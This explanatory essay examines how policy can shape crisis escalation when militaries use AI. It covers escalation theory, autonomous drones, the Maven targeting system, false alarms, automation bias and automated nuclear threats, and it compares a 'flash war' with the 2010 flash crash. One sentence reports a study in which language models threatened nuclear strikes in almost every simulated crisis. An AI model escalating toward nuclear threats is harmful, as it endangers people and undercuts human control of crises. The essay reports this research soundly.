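# How far policy can shape crisis escalation when military systems use AI

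## What is crisis escalation, and where does AI enter military systems?

A confrontation between states escalates when it becomes more intense or spreads to new places, weapons or parties. A crisis here means a period when leaders on at least one side believe that something important to them is under threat, that they have little time to respond, and that fighting has become more likely. Crises sometimes escalate into war, but most do not.

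Armed forces now use artificial intelligence in systems that watch for attacks, suggest targets and steer weapons. The worry is that events in a crisis may then move too fast for leaders to follow or stop. Governments can respond with rules for their own forces, arms control treaties, agreements on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet at close quarters, and hotlines between capitals. Judging how much these measures can achieve requires some older ideas about how crises escalate, most of them from the Cold War.

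### How a crisis escalates

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This is close to the definition in *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. An escalating act crosses a threshold, but thresholds exist in the minds of the people involved, and the two sides may not see the same one. For example, during its 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, NATO fired cruise missiles at an air-defence target because the missiles suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation.

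The monograph distinguishes three ways of crossing a threshold. In deliberate escalation, a government knowingly crosses one and expects to gain by it. Germany, for example, began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War hoping to strangle the British war economy. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war much sooner than Germany had expected.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but doesn't realise that the other will see the act as crossing a line. In late 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to signal that it would fight, but too subtly, and did not realise that the United States had missed the message. Historians long placed China's line at the Yalu river, on its border with North Korea. Later research in Chinese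 records suggests that it was the 38th parallel, far to the south, so the line was hard to identify even with decades of hindsight.

Accidental escalation starts from an act that nobody with authority intended. The cause may be a malfunction, a navigation error, or a unit that misunderstands or ignores what its leaders want. On 24 August 1940, for example, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its bombing campaign against British cities.

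Each type of escalation calls for a different policy remedy. Threats can deter a government from escalating deliberately, but not from escalating inadvertently, because it does not realize it is escalating. States can reduce that risk by making clear which actions they would treat as escalation, but a state that explains which attacks would alarm it most also shows its rival where it is weak. Accidents usually begin at the front line rather than in the capital, so the remedies are reliable equipment, training, and rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may fire.

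### The ladder and the fear of surprise attack

The best-known picture of escalation is the ladder that the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn set out in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. The ladder has 44 rungs and six thresholds, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). It starts at an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends at "spasm war", in which a state fires everything it has. More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons.

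In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn called his escalation ladder a "methodological device" for listing a strategist's options. He wrote that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He put great weight on thresholds, above all the line between using and not using nuclear weapons, because both sides can recognise it so easily. He advised preserving existing thresholds, since customs seldom come back once broken. New kinds of weapon may have no custom to preserve. For instance, it is not obvious whether sinking an uncrewed ship belongs on the same rung as sinking a crewed one.

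*Dangerous Thresholds* criticises the ladder metaphor for implying that escalation follows a single path and is always deliberate. Real conflicts can escalate in several directions at once: vertically, through heavier weapons or new kinds of target; horizontally, into new territory; and politically, through larger aims or looser restraints. States also escalate without meaning to. The monograph instead compares escalation to crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom. A climber may go down a little on purpose to find a better foothold, but may also slip. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch strategic studies centre HCSS, argues that de-escalation is hard partly because not losing becomes a goal in itself once a crisis has started.

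Whether a crisis becomes a war also depends on what each side could gain by attacking first. When neither side would gain, the situation has what is called crisis stability. The classic analysis is the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). It begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

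Schelling turned this into a small game. Each side gets 1 if there is no war and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks by surprise gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. He set *h* at 0.5, so that peace is worth more than a successful attack. Then he gave each side a probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. If *P* is 0.2 for both, a side that means to hold back can expect 0.64, against 0.4 if it attacks, so both hold back. If *P* is 0.8 for both, a side can expect 0.04 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, so both attack, although both would have been better off at peace. For both to hold back, *P* must be below 1 − *h* for each side, which is 0.5 in this example.

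In this version, when both sides know the two probabilities, the endless regress of "he thinks we think he thinks" adds no danger below the limit, and above it war is certain. To produce a spiral in which fear builds gradually, Schelling had to change the model by giving each side an imperfect warning system, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or the reverse. For a given quality of equipment, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A side that grows more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes a false alarm more likely and generally gives its rival reason to do the same.

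The model implies, counterintuitively, that a state can gain by visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying to improve its rival's warning system. More broadly, crisis stability depends on the rewards of surprise and the chance of a mistaken attack. AI could change both, for better or worse.

### Four kinds of AI-enabled system

An AI-enabled military system uses machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) or automated decision rules to help sense, advise, plan or act. The four kinds that matter most for escalation are autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, early warning and nuclear command systems, and cyber agents. Public evidence about them is very uneven.

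Debates about all four use the same shorthand for the human role. With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The close-in guns that warships use against incoming missiles have long worked this way when the crew switches them to automatic. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can step in once the system is running.

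An **autonomous weapon system**, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews's coverage of the Geneva talks, where states remain divided over binding rules for such weapons. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot makes the targeting decisions. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

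The systems that Ukrainian forces field in large numbers fall short of this definition. Most use terminal guidance, which is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight when jamming cuts the radio link. According to the newsletter Trench Art, this software reached short-range quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In one attack described in the AI Incident Database, two Ukrainian operators studied the drone's camera image and a map and agreed on a building. One of them flipped a switch, and the drone, a Bumblebee, flew the final attack without external guidance. A human was in the loop for choosing the target but not for the final flight, so the loop terms describe particular functions better than whole weapons. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t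 exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The Decoder, citing a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote that humans still make all attack decisions in Ukraine.

The drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said in 2026 that ten quadcopters had killed several soldiers near Bakhmut two years earlier with no human involvement after launch. According to the Ukrainian news site Главком, in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the drones flew three to five kilometres to a set stretch of the front and attacked whatever their recognition software picked out, while operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones reportedly found the dead soldiers and a destroyed truck afterwards. No recording of the attack exists, and the claim comes from the man whose company supplied the technology.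 Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such systems (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Kokhanovskyy said that nobody had used the method widely, because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. The test is plausible and would be an important precedent if it happened, but it is not evidence that such weapons are in regular service.

**Decision support.** A decision-support system gives commanders assessments, targets or options but does not itself act. There is strong evidence that militaries use such systems on a large scale. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), Maven now combines sensor data, satellite imagery and intelligence on enemy troops, and turns an observed threat into strike options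 for a commander. Users can also question it in ordinary language through a language model, an AI system trained on text. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to a September report (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

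Maven has also been used in a major war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026 and, with Maven's help, struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). It is less clear how much the software contributed to that pace. The Pentagon and Palantir, the main contractor, declined to comment on its performance, and Newsmax's article only assumes that it played a central part. Despite that pace, the war was still going on nine months later. A commander still chooses among the options, so a human remains in the loop, at least formally. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes the next step, so far only an ambition, which is a tool built on software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their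 own.

**Early warning and nuclear command.** Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack and carry nuclear orders. Much of this work has been automated since the 1960s, without machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes the night in 1983 when the Soviet warning system Oko showed an incoming American attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not answer. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

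The article finds only "nascent evidence, at best" of machine learning in these systems. It discusses pattern recognition as something states could adopt to detect missile launches, though designers would have to train it on simulated data because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. Russia has announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, but outside experts dispute how close it is to deployment, and some doubt that it exists. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

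**Cyber agents** are programs that search for weaknesses in computer networks, break into networks or defend them, with little human direction while they work. Armed forces disclose very little about their offensive tools, so outsiders know much less about what is in service than they do about drones or Maven. *Dangerous Thresholds* lists attacks on computer networks among the acts that could count as vertical, horizontal and political escalation at once, so it is hard to predict how serious a victim will consider them.

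### Where policy can act

Policy leverage is how much a measure changes the chance that a crisis becomes a war, or how severe that war is. Even a treaty with a hundred signatures has no leverage if every crisis would have gone the same way without it, while a technical rule about when a ship may fire could have a great deal.

In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, both claim the waters of a narrow strait, and their navies have shadowed each other there for weeks. A has sent in an uncrewed patrol vessel that can detect and classify other ships and, if its software registers an attack, fire without waiting for approval. An officer ashore watches the feed and can order it to stop. One night the vessel fires on one of B's ships before the officer can react. A's government did not order the vessel to fire, and it cannot tell from the first data whether the software misread the scene,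 the software failed, someone hacked the system, or B's ship did something that looked like an attack. B's government knows only that one of A's vessels has fired on its sailors.

If a fault caused the shot, this is accidental escalation. If the vessel did what A's navy had approved, in response to a manoeuvre that B's captain thought routine, it is closer to inadvertent escalation. B may well conclude that the shot was deliberate, and A will have trouble proving otherwise, since a government that had ordered the attack would also blame the software.

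Policy could change this story at three points. Before deployment, A could have left the vessel unarmed, tested it more thoroughly, or required a person to approve each shot, either on its own or under an agreement with B. During the incident, much depends on whether the vessel stops after the first burst and whether nearby crews have an agreed procedure to follow. In the crisis that follows, B's leaders have to decide how to respond, perhaps within hours. Their choice will depend partly on what A can tell them by then and whether they have reason to believe it.

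## How could AI-enabled systems worsen or calm a crisis?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, finds good arguments that AI will make crises more dangerous and good arguments that it won't, but too little evidence to choose between them. Most of the evidence comes from accidents with older automation and from survey experiments. Horowitz is an author of all the survey experiments described below, so they come from a small circle of researchers.

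### Accidents that look deliberate

In the hypothetical strait, A's uncrewed vessel has fired on B's sailors without an order from A's government. If B's leaders decide the shot was deliberate, they may retaliate. A's leaders know they didn't order it, so the retaliation looks to them like an unprovoked attack and gives them a reason to hit back, even though each side is reacting sensibly to what it knows.

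Software makes such an accident harder to explain. Outsiders can't see how much autonomy a vessel has, and one that chose its own target looks the same on radar as one under remote control. The accident could also have many causes. The training data may have contained nothing like the scene, or an adversary may have corrupted the data, fed false signals to the sensors or broken into the network. A third party could even sabotage the vessel in these ways to start a war between two rivals. A could try to prove its innocence by sharing the vessel's records and code, but these would also reveal the vessel's weaknesses to B.

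Support for this mechanism comes mostly from argument. The stray bombs that fell on London in 1940 show that a mistake can provoke deliberate retaliation, but human crews dropped them. Automation also might not make an honest excuse less believable, since B's leaders may find A's explanation more plausible if they expect software to fail. Policy can influence this mechanism more easily than most, because much of the danger comes from what B doesn't know. A can tell B some of it in advance, such as that the vessel has no crew and when it may fire.

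A state's own software can also make a rival's routine behaviour look hostile. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. Its biased output contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. A machine-learning system trained on a suspicious government's intelligence reports could become biased in the same way.

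### Less time to decide

AI has clearly shortened the time between finding a target and striking it. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), US Central Command reportedly used Maven in the Iran war to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before that war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with only twenty people instead of more than two thousand.

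The slower side may fear that it could lose a conventional war, or its own leaders, before it has time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It could then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors report an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. Or it could authorise lower-level commanders in advance to fire without further orders, which strategists call pre-delegation. Launch on warning gives up the chance to find out that the warning was false, and pre-delegation increases the number of people who could make a wrong decision to fire. Time pressure also pushes people to rely on quick intuition instead of deliberation. If automated systems on both sides reacted to each other, the crisis could escalate too quickly for people to control, which some writers call a flash war.

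The evidence for faster targeting is good, but the claim that it leads to riskier nuclear postures rests on argument. The Iran war can't test that claim because Iran has no nuclear weapons. Horowitz gives a reason to doubt it. Plans for using nuclear weapons often assume that a conventional war has already gone badly, so planners already expect stress and short deadlines. But he adds that some states run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle could damage a rival's ability to control its nuclear weapons.

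A commander can use the minutes that software saves to check whether the target or the warning is real, rather than to strike sooner. A government can require this of its own forces, though it may hesitate if it thinks its rival won't do the same.

### Why an accurate system can give mostly false alarms

When the event a warning system looks for is extremely rare, even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system examines 100,000 ambiguous events, such as odd flashes and sensor glitches, and exactly one is a real attack. The system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.1% of harmless events.

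About 100 of the 99,999 harmless events (0.1%) trigger false alarms. The single real attack triggers 0.99 true alarms on average, or about one. Only about one in 101 alarms is therefore true, so an officer who believed every alarm would be wrong about 99% of the time, even though the system judges 99.9% of all events correctly.

Even if the system caught every real attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise that to 9%. Adding a second system helps far more, provided that its errors are independent of the first one's. If both have the original error rates and an alarm counts only when both systems raise it, the expected number of false alarms falls from 100 to 0.1, and about 91% of alarms are correct. However, the chance of missing a real attack rises from 1% to about 2%. Two AI systems trained on the same simulated attacks might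 also well make the same mistakes, in which case adding the second would help much less.

The result also depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. Suppose that in a tense week leaders come to believe that 100 of the 100,000 events would be real attacks, instead of one. An alarm from the same equipment would then seem to have a 50% chance of being right. A false alarm is therefore much more dangerous in a crisis than in a quiet month, even if the technology works equally well in both.

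These error rates are invented. Nobody knows the real ones for an AI-based warning system, since designers would have to test it largely on simulated attacks. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), warns that greater reliance on AI in nuclear command systems may increase the risks from both false alarms and missed attacks.

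The best-known real case is the Soviet false alarm that Stanislav Petrov recognised in 1983, though the warning system, Oko, did not use machine learning. The case shows that a person can catch a machine's mistake before others act on it. War might not have followed even if Petrov had believed the warning, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. The case is also not evidence that people are generally good at telling false alarms from true ones, because the Soviet Union never faced a real nuclear attack that an officer could have wrongly dismissed.

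### Too much trust in the machine, or too little

A future officer in Petrov's position might believe a false alarm because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice more than it deserves. This bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses something because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both kinds of error in laboratory experiments. People who had a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people who had no aid. Some followed the aid even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

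A more accurate system can make this problem worse. Lauren Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An early-warning system that had been right for years would therefore be hard to doubt when it failed.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft. Horowitz cites this as an example of automation bias and blames false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe. The incidents show that misplaced trust in automation can kill people in war, even with trained operators. They reveal little about escalation, because the victims were on the same side and their governments had no reason to suspect an attack. They also don't show how machine learning would perform. And we can't determine from the outcome alone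 how much was due to the crews' trust and how much to a system that misidentified aircraft and left little time to check.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Lauren Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the reading and relied on their own wrong judgement. A rule that keeps a human in the loop doesn't ensure that the person will overrule the machine when safety depends on it, as it did in 1983, or accept the machine's report when safety depends on that, as it did in 1988.

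Experiments give a rough idea of who trusts machines too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer. They did so in 23% of those rounds.

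People who knew least about AI relied on the AI least. Reliance rose with knowledge and experience, peaked at a middling level, and fell among those who knew more. Average respondents were close to the peak. People with a little knowledge may therefore be the most inclined to accept an AI system's advice. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and this pattern reflects reliance more than error.

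In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Lauren Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and under half of the cadets invited to take part finished the survey. Those who took part were not tired, frightened or responsible for anyone's life, as they might be in a crisis.

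The evidence for automation bias is stronger than for the other mechanisms, although little of it comes from serving officers and none from a nuclear crisis. Policy can also address this bias, because a government can train its operators, tell them how often the system is wrong and have them practise on false alarms. But training can't make up for bad advice. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes a study in which language models threatened nuclear strikes, though did not necessarily launch them, in almost every simulated crisis.

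### Fear for the forces that would strike back

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons, usually on submarines or on missile launchers that move by road. AI could make these easier to find. Drones could watch a region continuously while software combined their images with satellite and other data to track the launchers in nearly real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines.

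If a government believes its rival can find these weapons, it has reason to fear losing them in a surprise attack, and in a crisis it might fire them first. In Schelling's game, better tracking raises *h*, the payoff from a successful surprise attack. If *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, both sides hold back only if *P*, the chance of an irrational or mistaken attack, is below 0.2 instead of 0.5. If *P* is 0.3, both sides could hold back before the change, but now they attack.

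The idea that AI will make such an attack possible faces strong practical objections. A launcher can move while a missile is on its way, so an attacker would have to keep track of all the launchers at once, across what may be a very large country, while the defender tried to hide them. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and struggle to communicate through water, and watching even the known passages would take a huge number of sensors. Horowitz concludes that progress in AI alone would not be enough, and that an attacker would probably hesitate.

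But the mechanism depends on what the threatened government believes, and it may wrongly believe that its rival has the capability. SIPRI makes the related point that a state afraid of being left behind may push more AI into its own nuclear systems. All of this is still argument. The problem is hard to address through policy because the drones and software that track launchers also do ordinary military work, and a promise not to use them for tracking launchers would be hard to check. A government can do more about its own side of the problem by making its forces harder to destroy, which gives it less reason to panic.

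### Threats that work because nobody can call them back

A state might also deliberately hand control to a machine to make a threat more believable. If two nuclear states can both retaliate, carrying out a nuclear threat would be close to suicidal, so the other side may not believe the threat. The standard comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who activated an automatic launch system would be doing something similar.

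In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

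In the two experiments with the public, each participant saw only one version of the threat. The second experiment used milder wording, which did not say that a computer would make the final decision. The Members of Parliament also read the milder wording, but because there were so few of them, each saw both versions in random order. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the threat under Putin's control.

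| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for using missiles or aircraft anyway | Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
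| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have judged the threat equally believable but felt less sure of that judgment, since nobody can bargain with a computer. Or they may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving in to something so unprecedented. The experiments did not test either explanation.

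Making the nuclear threat explicit also affected the MPs more than automating it. All the participants in *Out of the Loop*, the earlier version of the study, first read a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, an explicit nuclear threat under his control raised the MPs' opposition to crossing his line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added another 0.18 points.

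In a later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". They also point out that the survey differs greatly from a real crisis, because participants were told that the automatic system existed and was switched on, while a real government would have to work this out for itself. Leaders dislike giving up control and would have good reason to bluff, and no state would hand over its launch software for inspection. Still, even a modest chance that the system is real could make a government hesitate.

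If an automated threat works, the other side backs down and there is no war, at least for the moment. But a state that expects this may be more willing to start a confrontation. False alarms are also most dangerous here, because the system in the experiment fires when its sensors report a NATO attack, with no person like Petrov to question the report. If it had the error rates used above, it would fire by mistake about a hundred times for every real attack.

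The experiments suggest that automation can change what people say they would do, but they don't show that a government would give way. Policy could make automated launch less tempting. For instance, other states could threaten sanctions against anyone who built such a system. States could also agree to ban it, though compliance would be very hard to verify.

### How AI could calm a crisis

Many of the mechanisms above can also help calm a crisis. An AI system that combined more data than human analysts can handle might give fewer false alarms and miss fewer real attacks. If it recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think. The benefit would be smaller for a state whose rival has only a few nuclear weapons, because there is less data to process. Whether AI would reduce false alarms is unknown, for the same reason that its error rates are.

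Software might also protect leaders from their own side's mistakes. People make fatal errors in war when they are tired, angry or badly trained, and software doesn't get tired or angry. The Vincennes case partly supports this, since according to Lauren Kahn and colleagues the crew would have done better to accept the machine's reading. But it is only one case, and the Patriot incidents are evidence against the idea.

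Replacing crews with machines could lower the stakes of an incident. No crew dies when a state loses an uncrewed aircraft, so its government may feel less pressure to retaliate. Researchers have tested this idea in wargames. But drones could also worsen a crisis, because governments may send them where they wouldn't risk a pilot, and rivals may be quicker to shoot at them.

The strongest reason to doubt the gloomier predictions is that armed forces don't want weapons they can't rely on. They test new systems strictly, and Horowitz names the difficulty of validating AI as a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. Leaders also want to keep control of nuclear weapons for themselves. In 2016 the head of US Air Force Global Strike Command, Robin Rand, said he planned for the new B-21 bomber to have a crew because he liked having a "man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions.

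This caution also has drawbacks. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better repeating and breech-loading ones, and their army probably fought less well as a result. Horowitz expects trust in military AI to go through a similar phase. People trust a new technology too much at first, too little after some failures, and about the right amount only with experience. He considers the first phase the most dangerous for nuclear stability. In the second, officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm.

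States also differ in how cautious they are. Horowitz argues that governments confident in their ability to retaliate have little reason to risk using unproven AI in their nuclear forces. Those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted. Russia may be too, as it sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Authoritarian leaders have a further motive, because automation removes the risk that an officer will refuse an order to launch.

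## Why is a market crash easier to halt than a military crisis?

The idea of a flash war comes from the stock market, where automated trading programs helped cause a collapse within minutes on 6 May 2010. Defense One's 2015 essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* warned that autonomous weapons could react to each other in the same way. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, made a similar comparison in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices cross a set threshold, but Scharre pointed out that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". Some writers now propose building fail-safes for battlefields too.

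### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*).

Share prices were already down that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program's target was to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. A sale of that size would normally have taken about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

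High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within milliseconds, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began selling too, often to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, and because the fund's program was tied to volume, it sold faster. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which made stock prices fall too.

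By 2:45:28 buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. At that moment a safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-minis trade, paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but in its slides the SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause.

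The pause covered only the futures. Many firms had set their own systems to stop trading after a sharp price move, and as those systems stopped, individual shares lost most of their buyers. Some sellers were left with "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy at prices as low as a penny that nobody had expected to use. The Dow Jones index was down 3.91% at 2:40 and 9.16% at its lowest point a few minutes later. Most shares had recovered by 3:00. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the plunge, which came to more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

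In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, US Army officer Kyle Brown and his co-authors Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton describe high-frequency trading as the crash's main driver. This slightly overstates its role, because the firms traded much as they had on the previous three days and worsened a fall that a large seller had started. But it also makes the comparison with war more worrying, because no program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. Each did roughly what its owner had designed it to do, and the trouble came from how they interacted.

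### How exchanges halt trading today

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow, so it did not trigger. Regulators later lowered the thresholds, switched to the S&P 500 and added a separate rule for individual stocks. The SEC's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* sets out the current rules.

| What happens | What the exchanges do |
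|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% in a day | Halt all trading for 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| S&P 500 falls 13% in a day | Halt all trading for 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| S&P 500 falls 20% in a day | Halt all trading for the rest of the day |
| A share's price reaches the edge of its permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds | Pause trading in that share for five minutes |

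Each share's band moves with its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The 15-second wait is usually enough to avoid a pause. In 2025, only about 11% of the times a share hit the edge of its band led to one, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026).

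### What exchanges can do that rival states cannot

An exchange can halt trading without persuading traders to stop, because it can refuse to match their orders. American shares trade in many places, but the single-share rule binds 17 exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, and is backed by the SEC. The market-wide halts also cover options and futures, according to JD Supra. No outside body has this kind of control over A and B, the two states in the hypothetical strait. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it can't directly disable their warships.

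Even a stock exchange can halt trading only in its own market. On 26 October 2026 Brazil's exchange halted trading after the president's re-election. Brazilian shares had already been falling overnight in New York, as Exame's *B3 aciona circuit breaker pela primeira vez desde 2020* (2026) reported. A and B would be in a worse position, since neither has authority over any part of the other's forces.

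Market halts also depend on a number that everyone can see and nobody seriously disputes. A and B have no such number, only the data from A's vessel, B's radar and the accounts of B's sailors. Even if they pooled everything, they might disagree about whether anyone had crossed a line, as NATO and the Bosnian Serbs did over cruise missiles in 1995.

After a crash, exchanges can undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. This was messy in 2010 because they chose the cut-off, a 60% price move, only afterwards, and CME called for uniform rules set in advance. Still, thousands of people got their money or shares back. If A's vessel kills some of B's sailors, A can apologise and pay compensation, but B's government still has to answer to its own public for the deaths.

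Most traders also want the market to keep working, including many who would like prices to fall. When a price falls far enough, some people will buy because they expect to profit when it recovers. A five-second pause could do so much because it gave those buyers time to act. Nothing in a military crisis automatically restores calm in this way, though a mediator may try to. Both governments may want to avoid war, but each also wants the crisis to end on its own terms.

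Moving first can be an advantage in both a market crash and a military crisis. A trader who sells early in a crash gets a better price than one who sells late. But the late seller only loses money, while a navy that fires first may destroy the ships that would have fired back. A pause could even worsen the fear of being attacked first. Nobody can buy or sell the halted shares during a trading halt, but B could use a 15-minute pause to move its ships into a better firing position.

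Finally, exchanges get a lot of practice at halting trading. They paused trading in single shares 10,763 times in 2025, about 43 times per trading day, and a committee reviews the results every year. South Korea's exchange halted its main market on 29 July for the eighth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). By 6 November the count was ten or eleven, depending on the outlet, as IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* noted.

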